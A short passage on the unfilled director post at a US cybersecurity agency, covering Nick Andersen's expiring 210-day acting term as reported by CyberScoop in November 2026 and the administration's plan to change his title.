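The leadership problem has lasted longer. Plankey withdrew his nomination in April, and in June Mullin said a replacement was coming soon. None had appeared by 2 November, when Tim Starks reported in CyberScoop that Andersen's 210-day legal limit as acting director was running out (*Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, 2026). Garbarino said in the article that he would gladly support Andersen's nomination, and Thompson credited Andersen with bringing stability after "a year of chaos and incompetent leadership". Nominating anyone, including Andersen, would pause the limit. Multiple sources told Starks that the administration was instead considering changing Andersen's title to "senior official performing the duties of" director.
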